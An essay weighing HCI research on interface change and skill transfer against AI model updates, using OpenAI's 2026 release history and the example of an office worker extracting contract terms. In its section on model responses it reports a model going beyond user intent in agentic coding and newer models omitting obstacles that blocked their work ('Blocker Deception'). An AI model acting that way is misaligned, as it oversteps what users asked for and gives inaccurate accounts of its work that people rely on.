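# Do studies of interface change predict how AI model updates disrupt users?

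## What an AI model update changes for the person using it

A model update is any change by a provider that makes a deployed AI system respond differently. The provider may install a new model, rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, or send some messages to a different model. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, have long measured the effects of comparable changes in older technology. When a menu moves or a keyboard changes, people who had learned the old arrangement slow down and make mistakes, then recover with practice. Those findings may not carry over to chatbots, because users can see that a menu has moved, but a chat box often looks the same after an update.

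Suppose an office worker uses a chatbot to extract terms from supplier contracts. When she tested her prompt on old contracts, the model copied renewal dates reliably but got notice periods wrong when a contract stated them in working days, so she now checks only the notice periods. Overnight, the provider replaces the model. The page looks the same and the prompt still returns a table, but the layout may no longer fit her spreadsheet, the model may have skipped an unreadable page without mentioning it, and the renewal dates may no longer be reliable.

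### Controls, responses and errors

An update can change the visible controls, how the model responds, or which cases it gets right, and it often changes several of these at once.

Of the things a model update changes, HCI researchers know visible controls best. On 28 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed canvas, a separate pane for editing text and code, from its GPT-5.5 models in ChatGPT and moved those functions into the chat itself. That was an ordinary interface change, but it arrived with a change in the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster of the two models, so a user who struggled that week would have had trouble telling which change was the cause. GPT-6 launched in the Chat tab on 7 October and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, can choose whether to answer in plain text or with a diagram, a calculator or some other working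 tool. Controls can now be part of the answer and differ from one answer to the next.

The way a model responds includes its tone and length, when it refuses, how much it does on its own initiative and what it reports about its work. Initiative has changed a good deal in 2026. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks where it takes actions itself. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it can keep working on other parts of the job while it waits. According to OpenAI, if no reply comes, the model goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions. Someone used to a model that stopped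 and waited may come back to find that this one has already made some choices. Refusals change too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after tests showed them less resistant to attempts to get around their safeguards.

Changes in what a model reports are harder to notice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) documents one such change. The two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". Someone who had learned from GPT-6 Astra that a report without complaints meant a finished job could now be wrong more often. How much more often is unclear,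 since the rate in ordinary office work may differ from the rate in a test. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so the same model can report differently depending on the product it is used in.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that there was more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with" and that using them might take "a little extra work". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and judges that most feedback on Astra was negative, though this is one commentator's reading of the reactions, not a survey.

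The error boundary is the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong. Users get little help in seeing it move, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one and because providers describe accuracy in averages. In March 2026 OpenAI promised "more accurate answers" from GPT-5.3 Instant. An average can rise while particular cases go wrong for the first time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old model read 90 of the office worker's 100 contracts correctly and the new one reads 94. The new model fixes eight of the ten old errors and makes four fresh ones in contracts that used to come out right, so it makes six errors in all. But she checks only the kind of contract that used to fail. With the old model she caught all ten errors and nothing slipped past her. With the new one she catches two, and four go into the spreadsheet. The model has improved and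 her work has got worse. (Researchers have measured regressions of this sort between real versions; how common they are is a separate matter.)

### Which version answers

Whether a person encounters an update depends on how they access the model. Developers use an API, an interface through which one program calls another, and specify a version by name. The name can be a snapshot, which is a dated version meant to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at newer versions. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives examples from GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot, while chatgpt-4o-latest was an alias for the version then running in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the newer version's improvements to a dated model. It removed the alias on 17 February 2026 and had not published a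 snapshot of the later version when Wu wrote. Developers who had built on that version could fall back only on the November 2024 snapshot.

Using the API does not automatically protect people from updates. OpenAI's style updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February and GPT-5.5 Instant in May applied to both the API and ChatGPT. A fixed version does protect them, but only for as long as the provider keeps it running.

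People in the chat product have less control over which model they use, because the provider's software can choose one for each message, a practice called routing. In September 2025, as Wu recounts, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI added that October that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Paying users are also moved to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit, and that model may have had an update that the main one has not. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan and for those who had not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, according to the copy of OpenAI's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release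 Notes*, the change applied only to the fallback model. A Plus subscriber could therefore notice a change in style after reaching the limit. The Free and Go model kept its name, GPT-6 Luna, and the only formal record of the change in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listing is an addendum to the model's system card.

Providers retire a model by removing it from a product. OpenAI announced on 28 May 2026 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3, an older reasoning model, after 90. By then, only paying users could still select either model, through a settings menu. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first removed in August 2025 and then restored after users protested, left ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In each case OpenAI left the API unchanged at the time, so developers could keep using the model for a while after chat users lost access. Retirement also changes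 which model answers in existing conversations. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, existing chats continued with GPT-5.3 Instant or a GPT-5.4 model, so users could still see the old model's answers but got new ones from a different model.

### The pace of change in 2026

The dates below come from OpenAI's own notes and cover changes that a person using ordinary chat could encounter. They exclude models released only for programming or for developers.

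| Date in 2026 | Change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January to 4 February | Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, partly by mistake | Effort behind each answer |
| 22 January | New standing instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational tone |
| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, key information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
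| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser phrases |
| 28 May | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant | Shorter answers, fewer bullet points, no canvas |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in the Chat tab | New model and new on-screen tools |
| 29 October | Update to GPT-6, mainly for free users | Less flattery, more concise |

Between 22 January and 16 March the everyday model changed four times, at gaps of 19, 21 and 13 days. The first update made it more conversational and the next made it more measured, so a user who had adjusted to one tone got another within three weeks. For long stretches of the summer, the notes contain little that a casual user would notice. Updates came faster in the autumn in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tabs, which are for longer professional and programming jobs. GPT-6 Sol arrived there on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol began to reach subscribers a week later, and GPT-6.2 followed in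 November. These changes were less disruptive for Codex desktop users who had picked a model by hand, because OpenAI let the program keep their choice.

Models can also be retired sooner than they used to be. GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, by Wu's count. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach paying users on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI aims to remove it from the Chat tab on 23 December, 167 days later. These figures come from one company, and GPT-4o was unusually long-lived, so they are better evidence of how short a model's life can now be than of a steady trend.

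### What the user has learned

An update can disrupt the user's task model, which is what a person has learned about getting a task done with a system. It has three parts: what to ask and how to word it, what to expect in response, and which answers to check. Each part can come to depend on one version of the system without the user intending it.

Wording is the phrasing that a person has found to work. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied it in about 140,000 chatbot sessions by separating the content of a request from the reusable phrasing around it. People settled on a small stock of such phrasing within a handful of sessions and then used it for very different tasks. Some of this phrasing corrects the faults of a particular model. A user who was tired of long, bulleted answers in the spring of 2026 might have added "keep it short, no lists"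 to every prompt. After the May update, the model already wrote shorter answers, and the same words may have made them too thin. Organisations also store wording in custom GPTs, which are saved chatbots with their own instructions. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, OpenAI stopped affected business customers from creating new custom GPTs in October 2026, ahead of retiring the feature. These customers will have to move their tested prompts elsewhere, and the model may change too.

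Users form expectations about what a system will do and what its signals mean. A user who chose the "Extended" setting in GPT-5.2 Thinking expected a certain amount of reasoning. From 10 January to 4 February 2026, that setting gave less reasoning under the same label, because OpenAI had accidentally lowered it while deliberately shortening the other settings. OpenAI also tunes thinking time separately for each model and warns that the levels are not comparable between models, so the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning even without a mistake. Users rely on a similar expectation when they assume that an agent that reports no problems has met none.

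Checking habits are decisions about which answers to verify, based on where the user has learned to expect errors. They probably matter most, because it is hard to notice when they are out of date. If a prompt's wording no longer works, the user can usually see that the answer is too long or in the wrong format, and rephrases. An outdated checking habit gives no such signal, because the new errors fall in the answers the user has stopped checking. People would probably fix their wording within days but keep their old checks until a missed error causes a problem. This is an inference from how these habits work, not yet an empirical finding.

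### What it would mean to predict the disruption

HCI studies could predict the effects of an AI update in four respects, and success in one does not imply success in the others.

Direction is whether people do better or worse after the change, and on what measure. It is the easiest to predict correctly and the least impressive, because "experienced users will have some trouble at first" is likely to be true of almost any change. Size is how much worse people do, measured in extra seconds, extra attempts or missed errors. A forecast that gets the direction right but the size wrong by a factor of ten is of little use to a company deciding whether to warn its customers.

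The performance dip is the temporary loss of speed, accuracy or output quality after a change. Its duration is how long it lasts and how much relearning it takes to recover. In older software, a new version usually stays unchanged long enough for people to learn it. If updates come every two or three weeks, a user who needs a month of practice would never finish relearning, and an accurate recovery curve from a laboratory could describe a recovery that users never complete.

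Cause is the most demanding of the four. People may do worse after an update because of negative transfer, which is when what they learned on one system harms their performance on another. They may also do worse because the new model is worse at their task, whatever their habits. Or they may work as well as before but dislike the change itself, a reaction called change aversion that may fade with use. All three can produce the same complaints at the same time. One way to tell the first two apart is to give the new model to people who never used the old one. If they do just as badly as experienced users, old habits don't explain the problem, and a theory based on habits predicted the decline only by luck.

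## What theories of skill predict when a learned system changes

Users' old habits may explain a bad week after an update, depending on how those habits formed and how many still apply. Psychologists studied both questions long before chatbots existed, mostly using typing, text editing and memorised word pairs. Their theories give fairly definite predictions, some of which conflict.

### How practice becomes habit

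*Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces* (Raissi, Dimara and colleagues, 2020) summarises the standard account, in which a skill develops in three phases. The learner works out what to do in the cognitive phase and how to do it in the associative phase. By the autonomous phase, the movements are mostly automatic and take little thought. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a 1994 review of research on training, gives the example of changing gear in a car. A beginner recites the steps for each foot and hand, while a practised driver may not know what their feet are doing. Anderson (1985) called the process compilation. People first use general problem-solving methods, and practice turns their solutions into rules for that one task.

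People can apply compiled rules quickly but can't easily inspect them, so after an update they have trouble telling which rules no longer hold.

How much of this applies to chatbots is debatable. The office worker may skip the renewal dates and type her stock phrasing without thinking, but judging whether a summary represents a contract fairly probably never becomes automatic. The theories should therefore fit those two habits better than they fit her judgement.

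Practice pays off quickly at first and then slowly. The power law of practice describes the pattern:

y = a·P^b + c

Here y is the time a task takes and P is the amount of practice, such as the number of attempts so far. The time that practice can remove is a, the time that remains however much the person practises is c, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly the removable time shrinks. With invented values of a = 60 seconds, b = −0.5 and c = 20 seconds, the first attempt takes 80 seconds, the fourth 50, the sixteenth 35 and the hundredth 26. The task time falls by 30 seconds over the three attempts after the first, but by only 24 seconds over the next 96.

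An update can reduce P, because some of what the user practised no longer applies. It can also change c, if the new model is better or worse at the job. More practice makes up for a drop in P but does not lower c.

Raissi and colleagues note that the law fits data pooled across users. One person may improve in jumps, for example after discovering a search command, but the average of many people's jumps looks like a smooth curve. A smooth recovery in usage data after an AI update could likewise hide some people who recovered overnight and others who never did. Anglim (2011) recorded both method and speed on every trial of a text-editing task to study the link between them.

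### Same cue, new response

Transfer is the effect that learning one thing has on doing another. It is proactive when learning an earlier system affects how someone uses a later one, and retroactive when learning the later system affects how they use the earlier one on returning to it. Someone who uses an updated model for the first time experiences proactive transfer. A subscriber who switches back and forth between a main model and a fallback model experiences both.

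In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood published an account of when transfer does harm, drawing on paired-associate learning, in which people memorise pairs of cues and responses. As Raissi and colleagues describe it, retroactive interference, the disruption of earlier learning by later learning, grows when the cues stay the same but the responses differ. Someone who has learned to answer "table" with "river", and must now answer "candle", has two competing answers to the same cue. A different cue would be less likely to bring the old answer to mind. This version of the theory concerns the return to earlier material, but the same two answers compete when a person first meets the changed pair, so it is natural to extend the theory to updates.

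In Osgood's terms, a chatbot user's response is what they type, accept and check, and the model's output is part of the cue. If a new model lays out its table differently, the cue has changed and the user has some warning. If the table looks identical but the renewal dates are no longer reliable, the cue is the same but the right response has changed, which is the worst combination on Osgood's account.

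The analogy is imperfect because a learner in a word-pair experiment normally finds out quickly that "river" is now wrong. The office worker has had no such feedback, so she would keep skipping the dates even if her memory were perfect.

### Counting what carries over

The theory of common elements is older and deals mainly with how earlier learning helps, rather than harms, performance on a new task. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that learning transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share elements. In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen (2013) gives the example of Latin, which makes French easier to learn because many of the words are similar, not because it exercises the mind. However, Thorndike never made clear what counts as an element. The National Academies point out that a researcher who identifies the shared elements only after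 seeing transfer is arguing in a circle.

In the 1980s two pairs of researchers, Kieras and Polson and Singley and Anderson, used production rules as the elements of skill. A production rule has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and the rules can be counted in advance. If people learn such rules, the time to learn a changed system should grow with the number of new rules.

Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Acquisition of Procedures From Text*, tested this on a simple control panel. Three groups of 20 people learned ten procedures from written steps, each group in a different order, and had to carry out each procedure correctly three times in a row before starting the next. A program compared the rules in each procedure with those the group had already learned. Some were identical, some differed from a known rule by one term, and the rest were new. The number of new rules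 alone explained 69% of the variance in training time. People also spent longer on steps that required new rules from the first reading, so they could apparently tell at once what they already knew.

Olson and Olson (1990), in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS*, reviewed estimates of how long people take to learn each rule. Kieras and Polson's figure was 30 seconds a step, after 30 to 60 minutes of getting started. Other researchers reported 17 and 20 seconds, and Olson and Olson's best guess was about 25. They warned that people outside the laboratory don't learn under such controlled conditions.

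A single editing command is enough to show how the counting works. ED is an old line editor, a program that shows one line of text at a time, and a person deletes a line in it by typing a full stop and the letter d. In EDT, another line editor, the command is just d. In Emacs, which shows a page of text, it is control-k. A simplified set of rules for deleting a marked line in ED might be:

1. If no edit is under way, find the next mark on the printed page.
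2. If the current line is above the marked one, press Enter to move down.
3. If the current line is the marked one and the mark means "delete", type the full stop and d.
4. If the line has gone, go on to the next mark.

Moving to EDT changes only rule 3, so the user keeps three rules and learns one new one, which takes about 25 seconds. Moving to Emacs also changes rule 2, because Emacs uses control-n to move down, so the user keeps two rules and learns two, which takes about 50 seconds. A complete beginner has to learn all four rules, which takes about 100 seconds, plus the time to get started.

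The answer depends on how finely one divides the rules. Taatgen divides each rule into smaller parts, most of which don't involve a particular key. On his analysis, most of the deletion rule is familiar even in Emacs, because the person already knows how to read the mark, recognise a deletion and issue a command, and only has to learn the new keystroke.

Olson and Olson describe a more basic objection from Payne and Green, that what rules contain can matter more than how many there are. In Payne and Green's experiment, people learned a system of 28 rules nearly three times faster than one of 12, because the 28 followed familiar categories and the 12 required attention to complicated features of the situation.

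The rule count also leaves out the time a chatbot user needs to discover what an update has changed. Suppose the office worker has four rules: paste in the contract with the usual prompt, copy the resulting table into the spreadsheet, check the notice periods and accept the renewal dates. An update spoils the table layout and the dates. At 25 seconds for each of the two rules she must relearn, her estimated recovery time is under a minute, which is plainly too low. Kieras and Bovair's learners had written instructions and were told about each mistake immediately, but she has to discover which rules have changed. If four contracts in every 100 now contain a new error in a part she normally skips, and she spot-checks one contract in ten, she will process 250 contracts on average before she catches the first error. So after an unannounced update, discovering what changed may take much longer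 than relearning the rules.

### What the text-editor studies found

In *Transfer between text editors* (1987), Polson and colleagues applied rule counting to two full-screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave a command's action before or after the text it applied to. The model successfully predicted training time. It also accounted for large positive transfer between similar screen editors, between line editors, from line editors to a screen editor, and between text and graphics editors.

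Singley and Anderson's 1985 experiment, which Taatgen reanalyses, gives a sense of how large the benefit is. Secretarial school students who had never used a text editor spent three hours a day for six days making corrections marked on printed pages. Some used Emacs throughout. Others spent the first four days on line editors, either staying with one or switching to a second after two days, and then moved to Emacs.

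People who started on the line editor ED needed 115 seconds per edit on the first day, and those who kept using it needed 44 by the third. People who first used ED after two days on EDT, another line editor, needed 46. Dividing the switchers' advantage over beginners by the improvement of the people who stayed gives 97% transfer: (115 − 46) / (115 − 44) = 69/71. Changing line editors caused only a small setback, which had disappeared by the next day.

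Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules covering the three editors and predicted transfer between editors from the overlap in their rules. The table compares the predicted transfer with the actual transfer. It covers only planning time, since participants could already type well and most of the learning was in planning.

| Switch | Finding the line: people | Finding the line: rule count | Editing the line: people | Editing the line: rule count |
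|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 105% | 90% |
| EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 99% | 85% |
| Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 62% | 27% |

The rule count correctly put the two line editors closer to each other than to Emacs, but underestimated transfer in every case. Taatgen's smaller elements gave closer estimates for Emacs, 66% and 57%. If the same bias holds elsewhere, counting changed rules will tend to overstate how much people have to relearn.

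Since transfer was mostly positive, these studies are weak evidence that old habits harm people when a system changes. Singley and Anderson's switchers did far better than beginners, whereas negative transfer would have made them do worse. They still had a small performance dip, taking 46 seconds where people who had not switched took 44. A user complaining about an update is usually comparing it with their own work the week before, so the complaint can be entirely justified without any negative transfer.

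The studies don't rule out interference either. The participants had at most four days on their earlier editors, knew when they were changing, and received instructions every day for the editor they were about to use. Emacs also looked quite unlike a line editor. These conditions should have kept interference low. Raissi and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Walker and Olson in which people learned two sets of command shortcuts, one for Emacs and one for an editor called Express. Knowing one set did not affect learning the other, but learning the second interfered with memory for the first. The participants wrote the shortcuts on paper, so this study did not test people at work either. Kershaw (2006), in *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks*, called much of the knowledge of negative transfer incomplete and noted that its two main theories disagree.

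### Five predictions

From these theories one can derive five predictions about model updates that experiments or usage data could contradict.

1. Disruption grows with the number of rules that change. The rules that count are the user's, not the provider's. A completely new model that handles contracts just as the old one did changes none of the office worker's rules, while a small edit to the standing instructions could change several. Anyone testing this has to write the rules down before the update, or the argument becomes as circular as Thorndike's.

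2. Changes do most harm when the cue stays the same and the right response does not. An update that arrives under the same name in the same chat box should cause more errors than an equally large change that people can see. This can conflict with the rule count. A nearly identical replacement has few new rules but is easy to confuse with the original. One man whom Raissi and colleagues interviewed made more errors between two very similar phone keyboards than between a French and an English layout. That fits Osgood better than rule counting, though it is one person's recollection.

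3. Practised users lose most. On the invented practice curve, falling back to the level of a first attempt costs someone with 100 attempts behind them 54 seconds per task, and someone with four attempts only 30. Old rules are also stronger after long practice. In Anderson's theory, as the National Academies explain it, strength and specificity decide which of two matching rules takes effect, so a well-practised old rule should beat a new one for a while. In Taatgen's simulation, transfer from ED to the other editors shrank as practice increased, because later practice built rules that were useful only in ED. The evidence from people is less tidy. On returning to an earlier system, more practice with it reduced interference in some studies and increased it in others. Varied practice usually helps people cope with new conditions, so a heavy user of five chatbots may lose less than a heavy user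 of one. A fair test compares people with their own earlier performance, since experts may lose the most and still finish ahead.

4. The dip is temporary. Singley and Anderson's participants caught up within a day of changing line editors. In a small maze experiment by Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2014), in *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change*, people slowed sharply when they moved from arrow keys to a harder but potentially faster set of controls, and beat their old times after 20 practice mazes. If a loss never fades, either the new model is worse at the task or its errors are going unnoticed.

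5. Alternating between versions lowers its cost. People who go back and forth practise the switch as well as each version. Altmann and Gray proposed that an old value in memory decays so as not to interfere with the new one, and that the rate of decay adapts to how often updates come. In Raissi and colleagues' experiment with keyboard-like layouts, the loss was smaller on the second return to the original than on the first. The benefit probably depends on knowing which version is in use, and someone whose messages go to different models without notice may not know. Nor does a run of replacements count as alternation, since the old version never comes back.

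### How often the system changes

Most of this work deals with a single change followed by time to recover. Raissi and colleagues remark that experimental psychologists don't typically study even repeated alternation. A chatbot user may get the next update before recovering from the last. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much that could matter.

Suppose each update lowers a user's output by a fraction d, and the loss then shrinks exponentially. After t days the remaining loss is d·e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ is the number of days it takes the loss to fall to about 37% of its starting size. If an update comes every T days, one adds up the loss over the interval and divides by T:

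average loss = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ d·e^(−t/τ) dt = (dτ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

If the initial loss d is 20% and the time constant τ is 5 days, the loss halves about every three and a half days. The average loss is then about 1.1% with an update every 90 days and about 10.8% with one every 7 days. The four changes to ChatGPT's everyday model in early 2026 would give an average of about 5.4% over the 53 days from the first to the last, assuming each caused an initial loss of 20%. That assumption is doubtful because some of the changes mainly affected the tone.

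A user who fully recovers from an update loses dτ of output in total, which here is 20% of five days, or one day's output. The user loses about four days of output a year with four updates and about 39 with weekly updates.

The formula assumes that every update disrupts users equally, that they use the system steadily and would recover fully given enough time, and that the new version is no better or worse once learned. It also assumes that each update resets the loss to 20% instead of adding to what remains. If the losses add up, the average becomes dτ/T, which is 14.3% for weekly updates and still 1.1% for quarterly ones. The formula uses exponential recovery for convenience, but a power curve has a longer tail, so a small loss might remain weeks after an update, and the quarterly figure could be too low.

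People may also get better at adapting, which would shorten τ or reduce d. Varied practice and Altmann and Gray's theory both support this. But people may give up before they benefit from relearning. Rosman and colleagues let people choose between two sets of controls after repeated practice with both, and about ten rounds passed before 80% chose the set that was faster in the long run. With frequent updates, some users might never reach that point.

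Frequent updates need not do more harm than rare ones. If a provider splits a quarterly update that causes a 20% loss into 13 weekly ones that each cause a thirteenth of that loss, and the losses are additive, the average loss is still 1.1%. The weekly schedule is worse if every update also causes a fixed loss, such as the time needed to notice it and work out what has changed. That loss could be large when changes are silent. At ten contracts a day, the office worker would take 25 working days on average to catch her first new error, and a provider that updates every two or three weeks would have changed the model again by then.

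## Laboratory experiments on changed interfaces

Raissi and colleagues' experiment with keyboard-like layouts directly tests two of the five predictions, that disruption grows with the number of changes and that alternating between versions reduces it. People tapped symbols, such as a hat or a rabbit, on a tablet that showed 18 of them in a grid. The researchers avoided real keyboards because mastering even one layout takes days. The screen displayed four target symbols at a time. A green tick appeared after a correct tap, while a wrong tap set off a beep and the person had to try again.

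Everyone practised the first layout for about ten minutes. Their tap times fell by 300 milliseconds, or 25%, over the first four of nine blocks and then levelled off, so a practised tap took roughly 0.9 seconds. Next, one group used a layout with four symbols moved, another used one with eight moved, and a control group rested. All three groups then went back to the first layout and repeated the cycle once. Raissi and colleagues excluded four people who had done poorly in training, which left 54 in the analysis, 18 in each group.

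| Change in time per symbol (milliseconds, with 95% confidence intervals) | Control group | Four symbols moved | Eight symbols moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the new layout | – | +86 ± 59 | +170 ± 59 |
| First return to the old layout | −37 ± 48 | +52 ± 51 | +95 ± 61 |
| First return, unmoved symbols only | −37 ± 48 | +45 ± 60 | +72 ± 126 |

When they first used the new layout, the eight-symbol group slowed by about twice as much as the four-symbol group, a statistically significant difference that supports the first prediction. But people also took 70 milliseconds longer to find the symbols that hadn't moved, compared with 240 milliseconds longer for those that had, so counting the changed rules misses part of the slowdown. A break alone doesn't explain this, since the control group had a longer break and came back no slower than before. Perhaps people who had found a few symbols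 out of place stopped trusting the rest and looked before they tapped.

These two figures roughly account for the difference between the groups. Only eight of the 18 symbols were used as targets, and two of them had moved in the first changed layout and four in the second. The expected average loss is (6 × 70 + 2 × 240)/8, or about 113 milliseconds, for the first group and (4 × 70 + 4 × 240)/8, or 155, for the second. Both are within the margins of error of the measured losses. The second group lost more time because more of its targets had moved, and the delay per moved symbol was about the same in both groups.

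Going back to the old layout also slowed people down, although this time the two changed groups did not differ significantly. In their abstract, Raissi and colleagues write that even small changes produced a significant drop "for the entire previously learned interface". That is true of the average over all symbols, but when they tested the unmoved symbols alone, they found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.3), and the intervals for both changed groups include zero. With 18 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It is plausible that the loss spread to unmoved symbols on the return, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

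In the two groups that had used changed layouts, the loss fell from 108 milliseconds on the first return to 22 on the second, counting moved and unmoved symbols equally, which supports the prediction about alternation. The benefit may depend on how much has changed. Averaged over both returns, the eight-symbol group lost 91 milliseconds, almost as much as on its first return alone, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the four-symbol group. People also judged their own performance unreliably, and about a third of the four-symbol group thought they had got faster on returning to the old layout.

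Raissi and colleagues found no effect on errors. They suspect that the task took people's full attention, and that the same interference would cause more mistakes in someone thinking about an email. The people they interviewed remembered such mistakes, like pressing Ctrl+Q (quit) instead of Ctrl+A (select all). The consequences can be far worse with industrial machinery. Besnard and Cacitti (2005) studied a fatal accident with a machine whose controls differed from those its operators were used to.

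### Relearning a familiar keyboard

*Modelling Learning of New Keyboard Layouts* (Jokinen, Sarcar and colleagues, 2017) studied people with a much older habit than the tablet users, who had known their layout for ten minutes when it changed. Ten students, all experienced phone typists, typed with one finger on a normal Qwerty keyboard for ten minutes. After a short rest, they typed for another ten minutes on a keyboard with E and N swapped and A and O swapped. Because these letters are very common in English, the typists encountered the change constantly.

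Their median time per key rose from 0.37 seconds on the normal keyboard to 0.50 in the first few minutes on the altered one, then fell to 0.40 by the end. This is equivalent to slowing from 32 words per minute to 24, then recovering to 30. If the loss shrank exponentially, as in the formula for repeated updates, the time constant was about five minutes of typing.

That recovery time doesn't apply to a chatbot. Ten minutes at that speed is about 1,400 key presses, and the office worker who handles ten contracts a day would need 140 working days to repeat her task as often. She would probably recover in fewer repetitions, because she can learn more from one contract than from one key press, but a typist's recovery time can't be used to estimate how many she would need.

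Jokinen and colleagues also built a computer simulation of a person searching for keys, which suggests why an old layout gets in the way. When a key moves, the simulated typist keeps the old location in memory and adds the new one beside it. Each search then begins with a choice between two memories, much like Osgood's two competing answers to one cue. Afterwards the simulation updates u, the value it places on the location it chose:

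Δu = α(1 − R − u)

R is larger the longer the typist took to find the key after recalling that location. A location that leads straight to the key therefore gains value, and an outdated one loses it. The researchers fitted the learning rate α to the ten typists and got 0.02, so each search closes 2% of the gap between the current value and the value it is approaching. If search times stay the same, closing half the gap takes about 34 searches for that key.

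A stricter test used data that the simulation had not been fitted to. Dunlop and colleagues had earlier measured ten people moving from Qwerty to Sath, a layout designed to be faster while remaining familiar to Qwerty users. The participants typed at 64% of their Qwerty speed in the first of four sessions and 85% in the last. The simulation predicted 43% and 55%. It correctly predicted that people would slow down and then gradually recover, but it overstated the first loss of speed by more than half and put the last at three times its real size. Jokinen and colleagues point out that the simulated typist was faster on Qwerty than the real ones, at 30 words a minute against about 21, and so had more speed to lose. Singley and Anderson's rule count for text editors also overstated how much people have to relearn.

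For that reason, the simulation's other forecasts are probably too pessimistic. According to an Aalto University press release, *People find changes in user interfaces annoying* (2017), switching from Qwerty to Dvorak, a very different layout, added 0.6 seconds to the time needed to find a key in the simulation, and switching to Sath added 0.4. Returning to an acceptable search speed took a simulated 6.0 hours for Dvorak and 4.2 for Sath.

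### Switching to something faster

People can slow down even when the new system is better. In Rosman and colleagues' maze experiment, each press of an arrow key moved a ball 20 pixels. With the harder controls, players typed a sequence of four keys, such as q, h, h, w to go left, and each sequence moved the ball 120 pixels. Moving the ball 600 pixels therefore took 30 presses with the arrows but 20 with the sequences, if the player remembered them.

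Comparing two of the groups separates the effect of old habits from the difficulty of the new controls. One group began with the arrow keys and then moved to the sequences, and the other began with the sequences. The first group was faster at the sequences, apparently because they already knew their way around the task. Any interference from arrow-key habits was therefore smaller than the benefit of experience, and the slowdown came mainly from controls that were hard for everyone. This is weak evidence, though, because each group had only four people.

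Another group completed 20 mazes with an intermediate set of controls, in which three keys moved the ball 80 pixels, before going on to the four-key sequences. They slowed only slightly at each step and ended up at least as fast as people who had gone straight to the sequences, despite having half as much practice with them. The intermediate controls taught part of what came next, because the first two keys for each direction were the same in both sets. Successive AI updates may not build on each other in this way. The two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in early 2026 went in opposite directions, so the first can have done little to prepare users for the second.

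Rosman and colleagues did not observe anyone giving up on the harder controls. They assumed that frustration rises with the time a maze takes.

Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues (2011), in *Dips and Ceilings*, examine why few users take up the shortcuts designers provide for experts. They identify three problems: getting people to try the faster method, keeping the performance dip small when they do, and making sure the new method eventually allows a high enough level of skill. Their program, Blur, monitors a person's use of ordinary desktop software and unobtrusively suggests a faster way to give commands, called hot commands. In their user study, people switched early and kept using the new method, and both their performance and their satisfaction improved.

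Blur left the original software unchanged, so people in a hurry could go back to what they knew. Chat subscribers can't go back to a model their provider has retired. The results from Blur are therefore better evidence about optional changes than about mandatory ones.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

An adaptive menu keeps changing, whereas the systems in the experiments described so far changed and then stayed the same long enough for people to practise. The software tracks which commands a person uses and moves the likely ones to where they are quicker to reach. Of the changes HCI researchers have studied in the laboratory, this one is most like a shift in a chatbot's responses, because the system makes the changes while the user's task stays the same.

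Jokinen and colleagues describe an earlier study that gives some idea of how much a stable layout helps. In this extreme case, a keyboard shuffled its letters after every press. People managed 5.5 words a minute on it, compared with 20.5 on an unchanging Qwerty layout.

Real adaptive menus are much less disruptive, and people can do well with them. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people completed 12 tasks with a fixed menu and 12 with an adaptive menu that kept the most frequently selected items at the top. In the first 12 tasks, people using the adaptive menu were significantly slower. *Split Menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994) reports that they also made more errors. In the second 12, the type of menu made no difference to performance.

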